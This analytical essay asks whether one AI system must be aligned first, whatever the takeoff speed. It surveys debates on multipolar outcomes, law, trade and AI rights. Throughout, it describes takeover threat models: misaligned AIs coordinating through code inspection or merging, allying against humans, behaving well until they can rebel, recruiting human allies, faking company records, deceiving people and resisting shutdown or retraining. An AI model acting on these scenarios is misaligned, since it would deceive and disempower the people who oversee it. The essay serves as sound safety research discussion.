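# Must one AI system be aligned first, whatever the speed of takeoff?

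## What the claim says, and four things "first" can mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the person or institution it acts for wants. Most technical research on it has dealt with the simplest arrangement, one system working for one user. Researchers have defended that choice in several ways. One defence, the prerequisite claim, is that the one-system problem has to come first whether AI advances suddenly or over decades.

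Suppose ten companies each run a powerful AI system that plans, negotiates and writes software better than the company's own staff, and no company knows how to make its system pursue the company's goals. One company asks for higher profits and gets a system that inflates the figures its managers look at. Another gets a system that does good work only while someone is checking. The ten systems may pursue ten different goals that no company asked for. The problem is much the same whether the companies reached this point in a month or in twenty years. People who accept the prerequisite claim conclude that someone must learn to align one system before the situation can end well. People who reject it tend to reply either that ten rival systems would keep each other in check, or that the worst trouble would start after all ten companies had aligned their systems.

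### Aligned, misaligned, and maximizing

The narrow definition relevant here comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls a system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. ("Principal" is the more general word for the operator, covering any person or institution an AI system acts for.) The definition concerns motive, not skill. If a system buys apples for a principal who prefers oranges because it wrongly concluded that the principal likes apples, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. A misaligned system competently pursues something its principal does not want.

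Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, partly because nobody has a settled account of what "trying" means for software. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that people aim to reproduce as much as possible. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, distinguishes this "intent alignment" from "impact alignment", where the system also succeeds. Below, "alignment" means intent alignment.

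Arguments about misaligned systems often assume a utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value on one fixed scale. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which the sum of p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*), taken over every possible outcome *o*, is largest. Offer such an agent a sure 4 units of value, or an even chance of 10 units or nothing, and it takes the gamble every time, since 5 is more than 4. A misaligned system need not be anything like this. The one that inflates its managers' figures could be a bundle of loosely connected tendencies with no single scale behind them, and it would still be working against its company. (Whether the field's focus on one system rested on the maximizer picture is a separate, historical question.)

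### Counting principals and systems

Critch and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montréal, supplied a vocabulary for arrangements with more than two parties. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the use of AI as delegation and sort cases by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to. The number of humans comes first in each label. With everyday examples, the grid looks like this:

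| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | Single/single: a driver asks one navigation app for the way home | Single/multi: a homeowner's robot vacuum keeps setting off her automatic burglar alarm |
| **Several principals** | Multi/single: a family with different tastes shares one smart thermostat | Multi/multi: thousands of drivers follow rival navigation apps, which send them all down the same side street |

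A "single" principal can be an institution if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. So each of the ten companies with its own system is a single/single case, and the ten together are a multi/multi case.

Critch and Krueger say that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI has been single/single. They understand why, since it is conceptually simpler and making a system do what even one human wants is still hard in many domains. But they argue that single/single cases do not last. Once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders want a share of control over it and its creators start to disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reason to replicate what they have seen. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity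 thesis. If they are right, success with one system leads quickly to a world of many systems and many owners.

### Speed is one question and number is another

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This is separate from how many AI-enabled powers exist afterwards. A unipolar world has one dominant power, and a multipolar world has several. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, lays out the combinations of speed and number of powers in a small table. He wrote stories only for the multipolar column, so the unipolar entries here come from other parts of the debate.

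| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One country or company gradually turns a lead into dominance | Automated firms squeeze people out of the economy over years |
| **Fast takeoff** | One project's system improves itself past every rival in weeks | Two states' automated retaliation systems start a war over a false alarm |

All four combinations are conceivable, yet people often reduce them to two. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person asking the question describes having believed for years in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world". There is a real argument for the "therefore". Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If the climb from human level to far beyond takes three weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes ten years, the runner-up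 stays six months behind the whole way. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this kind of argument in *Superintelligence*. His main reason for thinking that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to take control of the world) is that the takeoff would probably be very rapid.

Conversely, Maxwell reasons in *John Maxwell's Shortform* that if a sudden takeoff is implausible, a single dominant power becomes less likely. A participant in the 2021 forum discussion gives a reason: when AI becomes useful earlier in its development, more actors have a reason to compete.

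These are tendencies, and there could be exceptions for both fast and slow takeoffs. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports that economist Robin Hanson, in his review of the book, doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that a gradual takeoff could also end with one winner. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the piece deserves less weight than its title suggests, but its flaws don't rule out a slow takeoff with one winner.

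### The argument in premises

With the terms separated, the prerequisite claim runs roughly as follows.

1. People will build AI systems powerful enough to shape the future, whether suddenly or gradually.
2. Unless someone learns to align one system with one principal, those systems will be misaligned.
3. One dominant misaligned system would be a catastrophe for people.
4. Many misaligned systems sharing power would be no safer than one.
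5. Nothing else, such as confinement, law or trade, will keep powerful misaligned systems safe for long.
6. Therefore no good outcome is possible without single-system alignment, however fast AI advances.

Takeoff speed appears only in the first premise, where it makes no difference because the argument divides the possibilities by the number of powers. Someone who switches from expecting a sudden takeoff to expecting a gradual one can therefore keep the conclusion, provided they accept that many misaligned systems are no safer than one. Without that premise, the argument covers only unipolar worlds.

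Takeoff speed may still matter to the second and fifth premises. A gradual takeoff gives developers more than one attempt, so they might learn alignment by trial and error, or contain the early failures while they learn. The forum questioner made this point, and Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who answered at length, partly agreed, though he preferred to say that the problem becomes "less hard". He notes that people can have faulty software in front of them and still not know how to fix it. He thinks the important comparison is between how long takeoff lasts and how long a solution takes. In his view, a century would be slow enough, but ten years would be enough only if somebody promptly found a simple and nearly costless solution, and even then companies, standards bodies and governments could take years or decades more to agree to use it.

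Byrnes comes closest to stating the prerequisite claim outright, though his version is milder. He calls alignment research a top priority in both unipolar fast-takeoff worlds and multipolar slow-takeoff ones, and he allows that the multipolar world needs other work as well. (He also discloses that alignment research is his job.) One of his reasons concerns the extra time, money or computing power that a developer must spend to make a system safe. Keeping that burden small helps a careful developer win a race with one winner, and in a world of many developers it makes it likelier that they all accept it. Every company might accept 1% more training time, but he calls the situation "much less promising" if safety requires a hundred times the computing power plus three years of testing. This reason doesn't depend on the six-step argument, so it would hold even if rival misaligned systems did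 keep each other in check.

### Four meanings of "first"

If all its premises are true, the argument shows that single-system alignment is necessary. "First" can also mean that this work must happen before work on other problems, that it is nearly sufficient because the rest will follow once it is done, or that it is the best thing for the next researcher to work on.

Road safety shows that "first" can be true in one of these senses without being true in the others. Brakes are necessary, because no road is safe if the cars have none. They are far from sufficient, because two drivers with excellent brakes still need a rule about who goes first at a junction. People can draft that rule before brakes are perfect. If every carmaker already employs a large team of brake engineers, the next engineer may save more lives by designing junctions.

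The reading of "first" as "necessary" has the widest support. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that failing at alignment as badly as possible would lose close to 100% of the future's value, though the result would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. Critch, despite his criticism of the field, also comes close to accepting this reading. He describes two measures as complementary and "arguably necessary": giving every AI agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and reducing the competitive pressure between agents. However, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, which means not building superintelligent AI agents, and from handling it, which can mean getting through safely while giving up the main benefits. Strictly speaking, then, alignment is necessary only if people build such systems and want what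 they offer. The essay adds that unless people prevent these agents from ever existing, they must eventually handle the problem or fail.

Byrnes argues for starting early, partly because alignment findings can influence which kind of AI people build only while the competing research programmes are young. He expects that once the code of a nearly finished, very powerful system is public, no one will be able to stop others from using and improving it. This is a good reason to begin soon, but it does not show that other work should wait. Critch and Krueger want researchers to think in technical detail about multi/multi problems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. Their multiplicity thesis makes a strict sequence look dangerous, because there could be little time between aligning one system and facing many. Critch goes further, arguing that progress in alignment speeds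 up the release of powerful systems, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

Few people state the nearly sufficient reading outright. Critch and Krueger describe a version of it as the optimistic view: given systems that serve their users, future people and institutions will coordinate by non-technical means. Their example in its favour is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexample is the "flash crash" of May 2010, which the trading algorithms of competing owners helped cause. Neither example settles much, but the fourteen-year delay suggests that the speed of takeoff does matter on this reading, because institutions that need a decade to respond may not get one.

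*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which every AI system is aligned and disaster still follows, so the nearly sufficient reading fails. Developers solve alignment and build AI that has broad human-level ability (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and follows human orders. Because takeoff is fairly slow, stopping everyone else from building AGI would be risky or bloody, so AGIs spread. Their owners then face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

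The sharpest disagreement is over what the next researcher should work on. Byrnes would have many of them work on alignment. Critch grants that single/single work is a good first step towards understanding multi/multi cases, but he gives preference learning, the study of how machines can infer what people want, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He gives 7 to computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions. He scores preference learning low partly because companies already have strong incentives to learn what their customers want. According to the notes to a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he thinks existential risk is most likely to come from side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners, which industry has no natural incentive to address. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective,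 and they don't depend only on a field's place in the grid. He gives an 8 to interpretability, the study of how to make an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people, even though he classifies it as single/single work.

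## Why many misaligned systems might be no safer than one

Ten misaligned systems owned by ten rival companies can look safer than one misaligned system in charge of everything. The systems have different goals, so people might have them inspect each other's work and reward whichever reports a plot. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) likens this hope to the checks and balances of the US constitution.

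Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a blunt reply in a 2022 list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. He imagined 20 superintelligences (systems far more capable than any person) with 20 different goals. He thought the natural outcome, in a line quoted in the discussion thread *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, was that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". A balance of power among AIs could therefore exclude people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* suggests that the AIs might deal with each other by voluntary agreement and still treat people as an unchecked government would. It describes something between the two extremes as likely, but says it is unclear which is closer to the truth, and calls that fairly scary.

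Yudkowsky's arguments are about near-ideal reasoners. Other writers reach a similar conclusion about AIs no better at diplomacy than colonial governments were, or simply about very large numbers of AIs. Someone who finds near-ideal reasoners far-fetched still has to answer these other arguments.

### Cooperation by reading code

Suppose one AI's only goal is paperclips and another's is staples, a pair Yudkowsky also uses. People have each AI inspect the other's engineering designs for sabotage. Each must decide once, at the same time, whether to keep quiet about the other's sabotage or report it. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the paperclip AI gets and the second is what the staples AI gets, each measured by that AI's own goal.

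| | Staples AI keeps quiet | Staples AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI keeps quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Paperclip AI reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the staples AI keeps quiet, the paperclip AI gets a payoff of 4 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If the staples AI reports, the paperclip AI gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. Reporting is better either way, and the staples AI is in the same position, so both report and the people are safe. In a single round, neither AI can punish the other later, but over many rounds, fear of retaliation might keep both quiet.

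Now suppose each AI can read the other's program before choosing. The simplest program that uses this ability keeps quiet if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise reports. When both AIs run it, both keep quiet and get 3. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other would then report, leaving the switcher with at most 1. Silence is therefore stable in a single round, without either AI relying on the other's goodwill.

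Exact copying is fragile. One stray comma would ruin the deal, and AIs from rival companies won't run the same text anyway. A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other AI will keep quiet. If it finds one, it keeps quiet too, and otherwise it reports. That looks circular, since each AI seems to be waiting for the other, but a theorem in logic gets them out:

1. Let C be the sentence "both AIs keep quiet".
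2. If there were a proof of C, each program would find a proof that the other keeps quiet, and so would keep quiet itself. C would then be true.
3. Both AIs can check this by reading the two programs. So they can prove the sentence "if C is provable, C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a formal system that can prove that sentence can also prove C.
5. So a proof of C exists and, given enough time to search, both AIs find it and keep quiet.

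Nor can a cheat exploit this program. Against an AI that always reports, it finds no proof of silence and reports as well.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot join such schemes because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. For readers who dislike the logic, he offers another version, in which the AI that draws up the designs could hide in them the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between designer and inspector. The inspecting AI would be able to see this, but people would not.

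In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis makes a related argument that doesn't require the AIs to read each other's code. On this view, reasoners become more alike as they improve, because they are all trying to be right about the same world. Each superintelligence could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, much as two criminals who know each other well can invent matching alibis in separate cells. Humans would be in the position of a third criminal, whom the other two barely know and who looks like the liar because his story is different. The argument is convincing for identical copies, but I wouldn't extend it far beyond them, because two excellent chess programs can choose different moves in the same position.

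Cooperation by reading code is hard because an AI must work out what a program made of billions of learned numbers will do, and must know that the program it is shown is the one that will run. The questioner in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 discussion, compared this to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to solve the alignment problem for themselves even where people have failed. That is plausible for systems far beyond human ability but much less so for the first ones to reach it. A participant in the 2023 discussion made the same distinction and advised against relying on either the presence or the absence of coordination. Takeoff speed therefore matters, because a gradual takeoff could give people years of useful work from AIs that cannot yet make such deals, while a sudden one might give them weeks.

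### Merging instead of trading

Code inspection lets two AIs keep a bargain while remaining separate, but they could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. Companies that trade must pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the firm working for its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, since AIs would merge by creating a third AI to act for both.

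In the end point Ruthenis describes, the original AIs hand all their resources to a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. Unlike a treaty, a complete merger leaves them without the means to break the agreement.

The weighted sum can leave one AI with nothing, though. Suppose the paperclip AI controls 60% of the resources, the staples AI controls 40%, and they tell their successor to maximize 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples. If one unit of resources makes either one paperclip or one staple, the successor will make only paperclips, because each unit is worth 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a staple. The staples AI would never agree to that. A lottery would work better, because a 40% chance that the successor makes only staples gives the staples AI as many staples, on average, as it could have made alone. The two AIs would still have to agree on the 60–40 split, and merging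 doesn't help with that.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people cannot count on such laws to protect them, as Hanson had proposed they could. Dai also concluded that merging could put safer systems at a disadvantage. If people can shut down or alter one AI, it seemingly cannot merge with another that doesn't accept such control. So a safety feature that doesn't hinder an AI's ordinary work could still keep the AI out of the winning coalition.

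Dai originally imagined AIs with explicit utility functions, which today's neural networks lack. In the 2023 discussion he replied that AIs which improve themselves would probably end up with a stable, explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from drift and manipulation. Even without one, they could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. He thought this would be far easier for them than the nearest human equivalent, which is perhaps having and raising children together. He also expected AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, to compromise most easily, which would be bad for people.

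### Alliance among rivals

Ruthenis accepts that code inspection is plausible but calls it "totally unnecessary". Powerful groups that hate each other already combine against weaker ones. For example, oligarchs who fear one another exploit the same population, and rival empires have divided up other people's land. He attributes this to the powerful talking to each other faster and more often than to the weak.

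He asks the reader to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe whose territory two hostile industrial nations want to colonize. The tribe member offers to show one nation where the resources are, or to lead its rival into a trap, in exchange for protection. The nation considers this sensible offer, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the offer to gain an advantage in those talks, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap harder to spring. Eventually the rival makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations reach a settlement that harms the tribe. With AIs, the gap between what people could offer and what the AIs could offer each other would be even larger. People might promise an AI two extra paperclips for good work while it is negotiating with another AI over a star system.

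Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued this from history in 2021, in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought AIs would probably cooperate well enough that "humans won’t be able to pit AIs against each other" and keep control of the future. The Spanish conquistadors fought each other during their conquests, yet by his figures they commanded a hundred times their number of native warriors and subdued populations 1,000 to 10,000 times their size. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards kept control and then fought among themselves for a while.

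Another commenter objected that the conquistadors met societies that had been isolated and were far behind in technology. Kokotajlo replied with British rule in India, which followed more than a century of contact and trade. The commenter also pointed out that a dictator can survive even if everyone who works for him wants him gone, because nobody dares to rebel first. Several AIs with different values might hesitate in the same way. But the commenter doubted that this would keep people in control for very long, and noted that measures against coups tend to make armies less effective, so governments in an arms race might skimp on them.

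In the 2022 thread on Hanson, Kokotajlo argued that even if AIs were only as good at coordinating as people are, a joint coup would be more likely than not once they had a high probability of success. He reasoned that all the AIs against all the people is the obvious way to divide up, whereas other coalitions would be harder to hold together. If every AI but one joined with people to defeat the remaining AI, the members would have to worry about which of them the coalition would turn on next. Since the AIs would be gaining power relative to people, the human members would eventually become a liability to whichever side they were on.

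A sceptic in that thread pointed out that people build AIs and put them into service, whereas horses did not build the humans who came to dominate them. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, at the technological level of ancient Greece. European traders arrive in 1500. Giant cliffs surround the island, so the traders can land only with permission, and the Atlanteans hire them as craftsmen, entrepreneurs and servants. Atlantean law lets natives use European inventions but forbids them to understand how the inventions work. This restriction represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge. The example is a good answer to the idea that newcomers who start as servants will stay harmless. It is less useful for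 judging whether the newcomers would have common interests, since he treats the Europeans as a single group, and rival AIs might not act as one.

A reply to Ruthenis disputes the assumption that every AI would side against people. It argues that AIs partly aligned with people would have a natural reason to band together around what they share, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The fully misaligned AIs might then form an opposing bloc. This is a serious objection, but it relies on the partly aligned AIs to protect people, so it gives little support to someone who expects to do without alignment altogether.

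This kind of alliance requires much less of the AIs than mutual code inspection does. They only need to find it easier to deal with each other than with people, and to have more to gain from doing so. Ruthenis assumes a takeoff in which no laboratory has a significant lead, so the argument applies to the same gradual takeoff with many competing developers that people tend to find reassuring.

### Strength in numbers

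Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Training an AI costs far more than running it. Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, which could bring their number into the billions. (He noted that a later arrival would make the starting number larger. By the same reasoning, an earlier one would make it smaller.)

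Karnofsky did not think that spreading AI among many companies and governments would help, because if the AIs are willing to work together, the danger depends on their total strength compared with people's. Unplugging them might not work either, because he expected them to behave mostly well until they had a good opportunity to rebel. Meanwhile they could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and have those allies rent property and servers in their own names. Or they could make a company's data centre their headquarters and fake its records so that it seemed to be earning profits.

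Karnofsky explicitly assumed that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, to ask what would happen next. His numbers show how dangerous such an alliance would be, but the arguments about code, merging or colonial powers are still needed to show that the AIs would form one. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also criticises him for leaving out geopolitics. It predicts vicious competition between countries over territory, raw materials, chips and AI technology, with some governments seeing a world under one AI power as close to an existential threat.

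There may also be fewer independent AIs than the number of copies suggests, which would make it much easier for them to reach agreement. Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* separates how fast takeoff is from how similar the resulting AIs are, and counts many copies of one AI as a very homogeneous case. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything.

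But even copies may not act together. In the 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo imagined billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working in jobs all over the world, who decide that they ought to be in charge. He wasn't sure what would happen. The questioner thought that cooperating with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial, and that most of the von Neumanns would end up working for whichever group of people had made them or worked with them most closely.

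### Harm without an alliance

Even if the questioner is right, people may still lose. Kokotajlo's 2021 comment describes a future in which the United States, China and others each have a misaligned AI, and the AIs never join forces. Each AI persuades the people around it that the others are worse. Most people suspect that their own AI is misaligned too, but they obey it because they fear the others and hope it isn't so bad. The AIs fight wars using countries as proxies until one AI, or one group of them, wins. By then people have handed over too much control to take it back. Kokotajlo adds that some people in Mexico did call on all the natives to unite and expel the Spaniards, but they were a minority and achieved little until it was far too late.

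He thinks that competition would favour the AIs that treat people worst. An AI that wins supporters with false promises has an advantage over one that tells the truth, and in a war, an AI willing to kill bystanders has more options than one that isn't. So a rivalry that keeps any single AI from taking over could also put AIs that spare people at a disadvantage.

This version requires the AIs to be persuasive, but not unusually good at cooperating or far beyond human ability. Governments must also keep relying on AIs they distrust, because they fear their rivals more. And takeoff must be slow enough, or even enough across AIs, for several to gain followers before one gets decisively ahead. Kokotajlo himself thought it more likely than not, though less than 90% likely, that one AI or family of copies would get that far ahead, or that the leading AIs would be too similar for serious conflict.

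The commenter who had argued with him about dictators expected a world of several AIs but did not recommend creating such a world on purpose. He worried that conflict among AIs with different values could cause enormous suffering, and in that respect he found several misaligned AIs more frightening than one.

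## The opposing case: numbers, law and trade as protection

If developers succeed at alignment some of the time, building several AI systems might produce at least one that takes people's side. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this case in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all its rivals, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them will be friendly. The philosophers think people would probably do better when many AIs share power, because even a minority of aligned superintelligences could act on people's behalf, and small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

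### How many allies are enough?

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 90% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%, compared with 10% if there were only one AI. But one aligned AI may not be much use against nine misaligned ones.

| Aligned AIs that people need, out of ten | Chance of getting them |
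|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |
| At least 6 | 0.015% |

With these odds, ten AIs are better than one only if one or two aligned AIs can protect everybody. If it takes three, a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned is the better choice. As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share settles near a tenth, so the outcome depends on whether that share is enough to protect everybody.

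For some disasters, a single misaligned AI would be enough, for example if it could build and release a deadly virus before the others noticed. Having more AIs then increases the risk. If ten AIs each have an independent 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is only 35%, compared with 90% for a single AI. Whether people should prefer ten AIs or one therefore depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence.

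The ten chances may not be independent, either. Companies copy each other's training methods, so a flaw in a common method could spoil every system at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all ten AIs share one draw, meaning that either all of them are aligned or none is, and a 20% chance that they are independent. The chance of at least one ally is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 65%, or about 21%. That removes most of the advantage of numbers, but it also removes most of the disadvantage. In the virus example, the chance that all ten AIs are safe rises from 35% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35%, or about 79%. (How similar models' failures really are is something researchers can measure.)

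Several AIs can protect people only if the first one doesn't eliminate the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between the first AI's attack and the second AI's defence. The first AI wins outright if its attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare. Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence. It is safe from day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days would finish too late. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the first AI wins easily.

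In this model, the length of takeoff makes no difference because both AIs go through it, so it cancels out. That result assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs and that neither can defend itself until its own takeoff is over. In a takeoff lasting years, a rival two months behind could probably start preparing long before its takeoff ended. The model therefore doesn't show that speed is irrelevant in practice.

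Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue provisionally that attacks will probably be quicker than defences, and that the lag will probably be longer than an attack takes. Either condition would be enough to leave one winner. They prefer a world of several AIs, but their own model gives little reason to expect one. They also warn that several AIs might fight a long and inconclusive war in which people die as bystanders.

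Even a peaceful balance might do people little good if none of the ten AIs is aligned. One reason is value fragility, the idea that two slightly different sets of values lead to very different worlds when each is pursued as hard as possible. Ten unaligned AIs that divide up the world's resources may use them in ten different ways, yet leave people no better off than if one AI had taken everything. Rivalry might stop each AI from pushing its values to an extreme, but it is hard to see why, since limiting an AI's share of resources doesn't limit what it does with that share. The worry is weaker if the AIs' values are only slightly off, because an AI with a somewhat mistaken idea of helpfulness is much closer to what people want than one that makes paperclips. But the most direct way for people to preserve some of what they value is to keep some of the resources themselves, which law and trade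 might allow.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want to live near people they already know and like, in a place where others will pay for their skills, goods are cheap, and they needn't fear for their lives or property. Few would look up how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson applies the same test to robots (his term for AIs in general). As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, he wants them to be peaceful and as capable as possible, because they will make better partners. If they get what they want by trading, he writes, "you shouldn’t much care what exactly they want".

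Hanson compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing where to live. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. He expects such a world to be rich enough for people to live comfortably on income from what they own, though he doesn't expect them to play a central role in events. His main condition is that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. A robot that seized human property would then presumably weaken a rule it also relied on.

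One reader asked what happens if the robots want to turn everything into paperclips. Another argued that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can surely give them other values. The second objection is serious because something has to make the robots obey the law. If developers build in that obedience, they have already solved a good part of the alignment problem. If police and courts enforce it, either they must be stronger than the robots or the robots must have a reason to enforce it on each other.

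A short reply to Hanson, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, offers a rough test for when that reason would no longer hold. It says that, at first glance, a stronger party would take people's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of what people would produce with it. Suppose a farm yields 10 units in human hands and 100 in an AI's. If seizing the farm costs 30, the AI gains 70, and the farmer can offer it at most 10 to be left alone. If seizing the farm costs 95, the AI gains only 5, so the farmer can offer it more than that and is safe. As AIs get better at farming, the penalty for theft has to rise to keep deterring them. The writer had doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful AIs, and reports a partial change of mind.

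Dai pointed out that AIs that merge would not need property law among themselves, so Hanson's proposal is most plausible while AIs remain separate and have reason to distrust each other. Another reader said the law must include effective ways to prevent anyone from centralizing power. That would be difficult, because people may no longer be strong enough to enforce the law.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers a milder fear, that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. Shared values make this worse, because neighbours who prefer mountains don't bid up seaside prices. This is a good answer to the claim that different values always mean conflict, but an AI with no interest in sea views may still want the land for its power stations. Hanson himself mentions horses, most of which could not earn enough to live on.

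### Making peace pay

Goldstein has also worked with the legal scholar Peter Salib on how to give misaligned AIs a reason to keep the peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that the law now treats an AI as its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a strong incentive to switch the first AI off or retrain it. The AI can predict this and has reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, reason to act more forcefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other even though both would lose a great deal in a fight.

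Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would do little good, since the AI already expects people to shut it down. They argue that a right to stay switched on wouldn't reliably help either, because people cannot credibly promise to respect it as AIs become more capable, and because it benefits AIs only at people's expense. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The law already gives these rights to corporations, which they describe as misaligned, goal-seeking agents too.

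The contracts would be billions of ordinary bargains rather than peace treaties, because if either side broke a peace treaty, there would be nobody left to sue. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future ones. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

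Whether trade protects people can depend on how long an AI expects it to last. Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, and the AI values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Trade that continues forever is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 20. If attacking people would gain the AI 12, it does better to trade. But if it expects people to have nothing left to sell after five years, trade is worth only about 4.5, and it does better to attack.

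Salib and Goldstein think that, because of comparative advantage, people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better at every valuable task. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing power either to design drugs worth 1,000 units or to run a robot that does repairs worth 50. It should design drugs and pay a person 40 to do the repairs, even if the robot would do them better. This trade works as long as computing power is scarce and a person can live on 40. If the AI can add another chip and another robot for 5 an hour, it has no reason to hire anyone.

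In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to systems far more powerful than people. He draws on older economic ideas about what restrains the powerful, such as the idea that a ruler with a stake in everything his subjects produce loses income by ruining them. In Thompson's simple model, a greedy superintelligence refrains from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions. That is some comfort, but the standard is low, because a ruler who takes 80% of the harvest every year also meets it.

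Goldstein's own paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives more reason for doubt. It treats war as a failure to bargain. Suppose people and AIs must divide something worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. If each side would win half the time, each expects 40 from fighting, so both do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each. But if each side believes it would win 70% of the time, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give them both 60. Goldstein thinks disagreements about who would win are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war against AIs would have no precedent.

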